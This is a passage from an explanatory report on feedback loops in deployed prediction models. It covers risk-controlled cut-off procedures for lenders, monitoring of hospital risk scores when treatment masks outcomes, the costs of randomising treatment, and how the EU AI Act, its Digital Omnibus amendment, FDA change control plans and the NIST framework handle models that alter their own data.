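Suppose the loss is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves automatically and who later fall seriously behind on payments. The limit is 0.30, the sampling margin is 0.03 and τ is 1.4. If current data give a loss of 0.05 at a cut-off of 15%, the sum is 0.05 + 0.03 + 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.29, which is within the limit. A cut-off of 20% with a loss of 0.07 would give 0.38, which is too high. The lender therefore moves to 15%, lets applicants react, collects new data and repeats the calculation. The τ term now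 applies only to the distance from 15%, so the lender can move further. The lender stops when the permitted steps become very small.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a confidence the lender chooses, every cut-off the procedure uses keeps the risk within the limit, and the last one brings it close to the limit. They tested the procedure on real credit records, simulating applicants who could cut their forecast risk by up to 30 points if that would get them approved. The procedure kept the risk within the limit when τ was at least 1.38, the upper bound on the true sensitivity, and also for some smaller values. Larger values of τ required more rounds. However, the limit of 0.30 was lax. Only half of the applicants fell seriously behind, so a lender could have approved 60% of that half and still met the limit.

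A lender would have to guess the sensitivity before starting, perhaps from a small randomised experiment. The guarantee also requires losses to change smoothly with the cut-off. If a thousand applicants have the same score, raising the cut-off past that score changes the treatment of all of them at once, so losses can jump. Farina and Perdomo consider such jumps common in medicine and education, where people act on thresholds.

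The lender also can't calculate the loss at a higher cut-off if human reviewers have turned down some of the applicants it would cover, because those applicants have no repayment records. The credit simulation avoided this problem because its records included everyone's outcome.

### Monitoring when treatment hides the outcome

Feedback can change after a successful test, so an institution has to keep checking. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that forecasts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A correct forecast can look wrong if a follow-up appointment prevents the return.

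Their monitors use a running total of errors, a standard tool in factory quality control. Suppose a hospital requires that 80% of the patients the model flags have the predicted outcome. Each correct flag subtracts 0.2 from the total, and each wrong one adds 0.8. At 80% precision the total stays around zero, while at 70% it rises by about 10 for every 100 flagged patients. The monitor sounds an alarm when the total has risen too far above any earlier point.

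If doctors book appointments for 90% of flagged patients, the inverse probability weighting described earlier counts each untreated patient as ten, so a few unusual patients can greatly change the count. The hospital can keep these weights moderate by assigning treatment at random. It can still favour the recommended treatment. For example, if it randomly assigns 70% of flagged patients to that treatment, each untreated patient counts as about three.

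Feng and colleagues compared several monitors in simulations where patients' risks suddenly increased after the 500th patient. A monitor that ignored treatment was the quickest to sound an alarm when the change affected everyone, partly because treatment had already lowered the model's apparent precision. But it could be among the slowest when the change affected only some patients.

The best monitor that allowed for treatment checked whether forecasts were too extreme for the treatment each patient received. If the model forecasts a 70% risk of return for patients who get a follow-up and only 50% of them return, the monitor's total rises. This check needs no weights, and it worked about as well without randomising as with it. Its alarms are harder to interpret, since the model may have been too extreme from the start. The check also assumes that the hospital recorded everything that influenced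 both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

Randomising treatment helped in some simulations and slowed detection in others. When the risk changed only for patients without a follow-up, ordinary practice revealed the change sooner because it included more of those patients than the randomised scheme did. Randomising treatment also would not correct every bias. For example, doctors might consult the model only for difficult cases, or a hospital might readmit people more readily because the model had once given them a high score.

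### When randomising means withholding

Deciding by coin toss costs money in trading and may harm patients in a hospital. Of the flagged patients described earlier, half deteriorate without treatment and 20% deteriorate with it. If a hospital randomly withheld treatment from 30 of 1,000 such patients, it would expect nine extra deteriorations. The estimated effect of treatment would be clear, at about three times its standard error.

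Testing a treatment with a smaller effect can do more total harm, even though each patient runs less risk. If treatment reduced the risk by three percentage points instead of 30, the hospital would have to withhold it from about 3,000 patients to get an equally clear result. About 90 more of them would deteriorate, ten times as many as in the test of the larger effect. A hospital that already has good evidence for a treatment should use that evidence rather than repeat the experiment to monitor its software.

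The case for randomising is stronger when some people will go without help anyway. If doctors have time for only 120 of 200 flagged patients, a lottery among patients with similar needs withholds no care that the hospital could have provided. Randomising is also fair close to the cut-off, where the choice is nearly arbitrary. A police force could choose at random among the map boxes ranked just above and just below its daily limit of 20. It would learn the effect of patrols in those boxes, though perhaps not in the busiest ones. Patrols can also harm residents through unnecessary stops, so residents of a box without a patrol aren't necessarily worse off.

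Institutions can also randomise a nudge, such as a reminder, and leave the decision to staff. Suppose a reminder raises the share of patients who get a follow-up from 40% to 70%. If the reminder affects outcomes only through follow-up, dividing the difference in outcomes between the reminder and no-reminder groups by 0.3 gives the effect of follow-up on the patients whose care the reminder changed. Doctors can still treat anyone they are worried about, but the hospital needs about 11 times as many patients to get the same precision as it would by randomising follow-up itself.

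### Choosing a design

An institution could choose among these designs as follows.

1. Name the quantity that would change the decision, such as the loss at full adoption, and list the ways deployment could affect it. If people might alter their features, tossing coins over individual decisions won't be enough.
2. Look for variation in the existing records. If the old predictions are on file and were partly random or rounded, estimate their effect before running anything new.
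3. Simulate the range of responses that those estimates allow. If the same model wins throughout, an experiment to choose between the models is unnecessary.
4. If cases don't affect one another, randomise the action, and withhold it from as few people as the required precision permits. If they do, or if competing models learn from the same data, randomise separate groups.
5. Raise adoption in stages when the effect may depend on scale, and set the length of each stage by how slowly people react. Where mistakes are costly, start from a safe setting and limit each step.
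6. Before launch, arrange to record every prediction, the action that followed and the reason for it, and decide what size of error will stop the rollout.

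## What do certification rules ask of systems with feedback loops?

Institutions usually run these experiments by choice. The European Union's AI Act doesn't prescribe any of them, but makers of "high-risk" AI systems must show that the systems meet certain requirements before selling them or putting them to use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

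### What makers must show before sale

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker, or "provider", must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If the provider measured that accuracy on data from before deployment, feedback can make the figure wrong soon after launch.

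Under Article 43, providers of hiring, credit and education systems carry out the assessment themselves. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess products. Medical devices go through the procedure in medical device law, which often involves a notified body too. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues question whether several procedures taken from product law are suitable for AI in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*.

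The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the harmonised standards were late. These technical documents turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into criteria a provider can test, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Without them, each provider has to work out for itself how much feedback is acceptable.

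### What counts as a change

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

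Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them. For example, a provider might declare that its hiring filter will update every week from recruiters' decisions, and that the shortlisting rates for men and women will stay within three percentage points of each other. An update within those limits would need no new assessment.

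*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), considers a retailer that buys a hiring filter for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the filter to judge staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos, the changes are probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer retrains the filter on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings screen.

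The answer depends partly on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a reason to define it broadly. CERRE suggests that regulators publish criteria and lists of examples, with numerical thresholds where feasible. (The series that includes this paper had support or input from companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how often providers must repeat an assessment.)

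### The duty on feedback loops

Article 15(4) explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must develop these systems in a way that removes or minimises the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

The scope of this duty depends on what "continue to learn" means. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On that reading, a model that engineers retrain once a year might fall outside the duty, even though its old forecasts influence its new training data in the same way.

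The words "biased" and "input" may also narrow the duty. A hospital model's correct warnings can distort later records without being biased. The bank's surcharge changed whether people defaulted, which is an outcome, not an input. A court could reasonably count those defaults as input if the bank's model keeps learning, because they become training data, but a frozen model never receives them.

### Frozen models

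The lender described earlier never changed its model, but the share of applicants the model turned down rose from 4.8% to 13.2% because different people applied. Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a change to the AI system, so a change in the applicants would not trigger a new assessment, however much it affected the model's accuracy. The duty on feedback loops would not apply either, because the model has stopped learning.

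CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital that uses software from several vendors. One system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second monitors the patients on the ward afterwards and uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now gets scores that its maker never tested it on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Possibly neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

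Other parts of Article 15 also apply to frozen systems, which narrows the gap. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors in their environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules require resilience against disruptions to performance. A fall in accuracy caused by a model's own deployment seems to be such a disruption. A provider could reply that the legislators mentioned feedback loops only for systems that keep learning, and so meant to exclude frozen ones. No court has tested this argument, since the duties don't yet apply.

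A duty to perform consistently also fits badly with predictions meant to prevent harm. When successful treatment reduced the hospital model's precision from 50% to 20%, the accuracy its provider had declared was no longer correct. Retraining the model to restore the old figure could make patients worse off.

The Omnibus leaves a wider gap for systems already on sale. If a provider sells the first copy of a hiring filter before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to that filter only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt. An unchanged filter could therefore keep changing who applies for jobs for years without any duty under the Act to monitor the effect. But a redesign to correct the problem might trigger all the duties at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

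### Risk management, monitoring and users' duties

For systems the Act does cover, Article 9 probably best addresses the problem of frozen models. It requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, test the system before sale against measures chosen in advance, and take account of what they learn from monitoring. Researchers have written so much about feedback in hospital models that a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information, but telling hospitals to record whom they treat would count as giving such information.

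Article 10 also requires providers to check their training and test data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This also applies to frozen models, although the data date from before the sale.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale, so they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring should reveal a drop in a model's precision, for example from 50% to 20%. But providers won't be able to tell why it fell unless the data also record who received treatment and, ideally, include a comparison group.

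Monitoring for falling accuracy can also miss a self-confirming loop, because the new records keep matching the forecast, as they did with the 90:10 police patrols.

The details of monitoring are not yet settled. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a binding template and requires the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring filters begin. In that guidance, the Commission could ask providers to record the actions that followed each forecast, which would cost much less than running an experiment.

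Under Article 26, the organisation that uses a system, or "deployer", must follow the instructions, monitor the system, report risks to the provider and keep logs for at least six months, a minimum that may be too short to reveal a slow loop. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that chooses which records to feed into a hiring filter still can't control which applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the filter.

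The Omnibus also lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. This permission specifically covers cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and is not limited to systems that keep learning. An employer could use ethnicity data to check whether a hiring filter that no longer learns was discouraging applicants from one ethnic group, but is not required to.

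Providers can observe some real reactions before certification, because Article 60 allows them to test high-risk systems in real conditions under an approved plan. The Omnibus extended this option to products such as medical devices. The tests can last six months and can be extended by another six. If a tenth of the reaction still to come appeared each month, a six-month test would show 47% of the full reaction and a twelve-month test would show 72%.

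### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with planned updates through predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the changes when it reviews the original marketing application, so the maker can introduce them later without a new one. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain:

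- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Changes outside the plan may need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart in the guidance that helps makers decide whether one is needed.

The FDA's outline does not list an update's effect on future data as a separate item. A maker could include it in the impact assessment, and should if doctors will act on the new forecasts. But the plan covers only modifications, so it leaves out a frozen device that changes its own inputs, as the EU's definition of substantial modification does.

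In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for AI in general. The framework advises organisations to monitor how a system behaves in use, collect feedback from users, and plan how to respond to incidents or withdraw the system. It also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. An employer could apply this advice to a hiring filter, which the FDA's rules don't cover. But the advice is general enough that an organisation could follow it and record every change in its data without asking whether its own system had caused the change.

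### A hospital risk score under both regimes

Suppose a maker sells the hospital model from the earlier example, which flags 200 of 1,000 patients and forecasts a 50% risk for each. Doctors treat anyone whose forecast risk is above 30%. The maker tells regulators in advance that it will retrain the model every year on the latest records and will release the new version if its average squared loss on those records is lower than the old version's.

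In the first year, treatment works and only 20% of the flagged patients deteriorate. The model has not changed, so it needs neither a new EU assessment nor a new FDA application. After retraining, the model forecasts a 20% risk for the same group, which is below the cut-off for treatment.

| Flagged patients only | Forecast | Deteriorate | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, on the year's records | 50% | 20% | 0.25 |
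| New model, on the same records | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| New model, after release | 20% | 50% | 0.34 |

The new version passes the test easily. If regulators had accepted the plan, the maker could release it in Europe or the United States without further review. Doctors would then stop treating the group, and 100 of the 200 patients would deteriorate instead of 40.

Under either regime, the maker could write a better plan. It could promise to predict the risk each patient would face without treatment, or to release each version in randomly chosen wards first and withdraw it if more patients deteriorate there than in other wards. An assessor who understood feedback might insist on one of these. In the EU, a notified body could often do so for a medical device, but a hiring filter has no outside assessor.

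### Certifying the process

One response to constant updates is to certify the process a company uses to retrain, test and monitor its systems, instead of each version. The FDA's plans and the EU's exception for planned changes both partly take this approach. The case for it is strong when a system is retrained often, because a test of the first version is weak evidence about the tenth. Repeating the full assessment for every update could also discourage companies from correcting mistakes.

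The objection to process certification is that it weakens the test, because a company could release versions that no outsider has examined, within limits it proposed itself. In the hospital example, the company follows its approved process at every step and still harms patients.

The objection is right about that process, but a new assessment of each version might not have helped. An assessor who used the same records would also have seen the loss fall from 0.25 to 0.16, and might have approved the update. The assessor would need evidence of what happens once doctors act on the new forecasts, which no test on stored records can provide. A certified process could require the company to gather that evidence after every update, for instance by keeping a comparison group of wards, and to agree in advance how many extra deteriorations would make it withdraw the new version.
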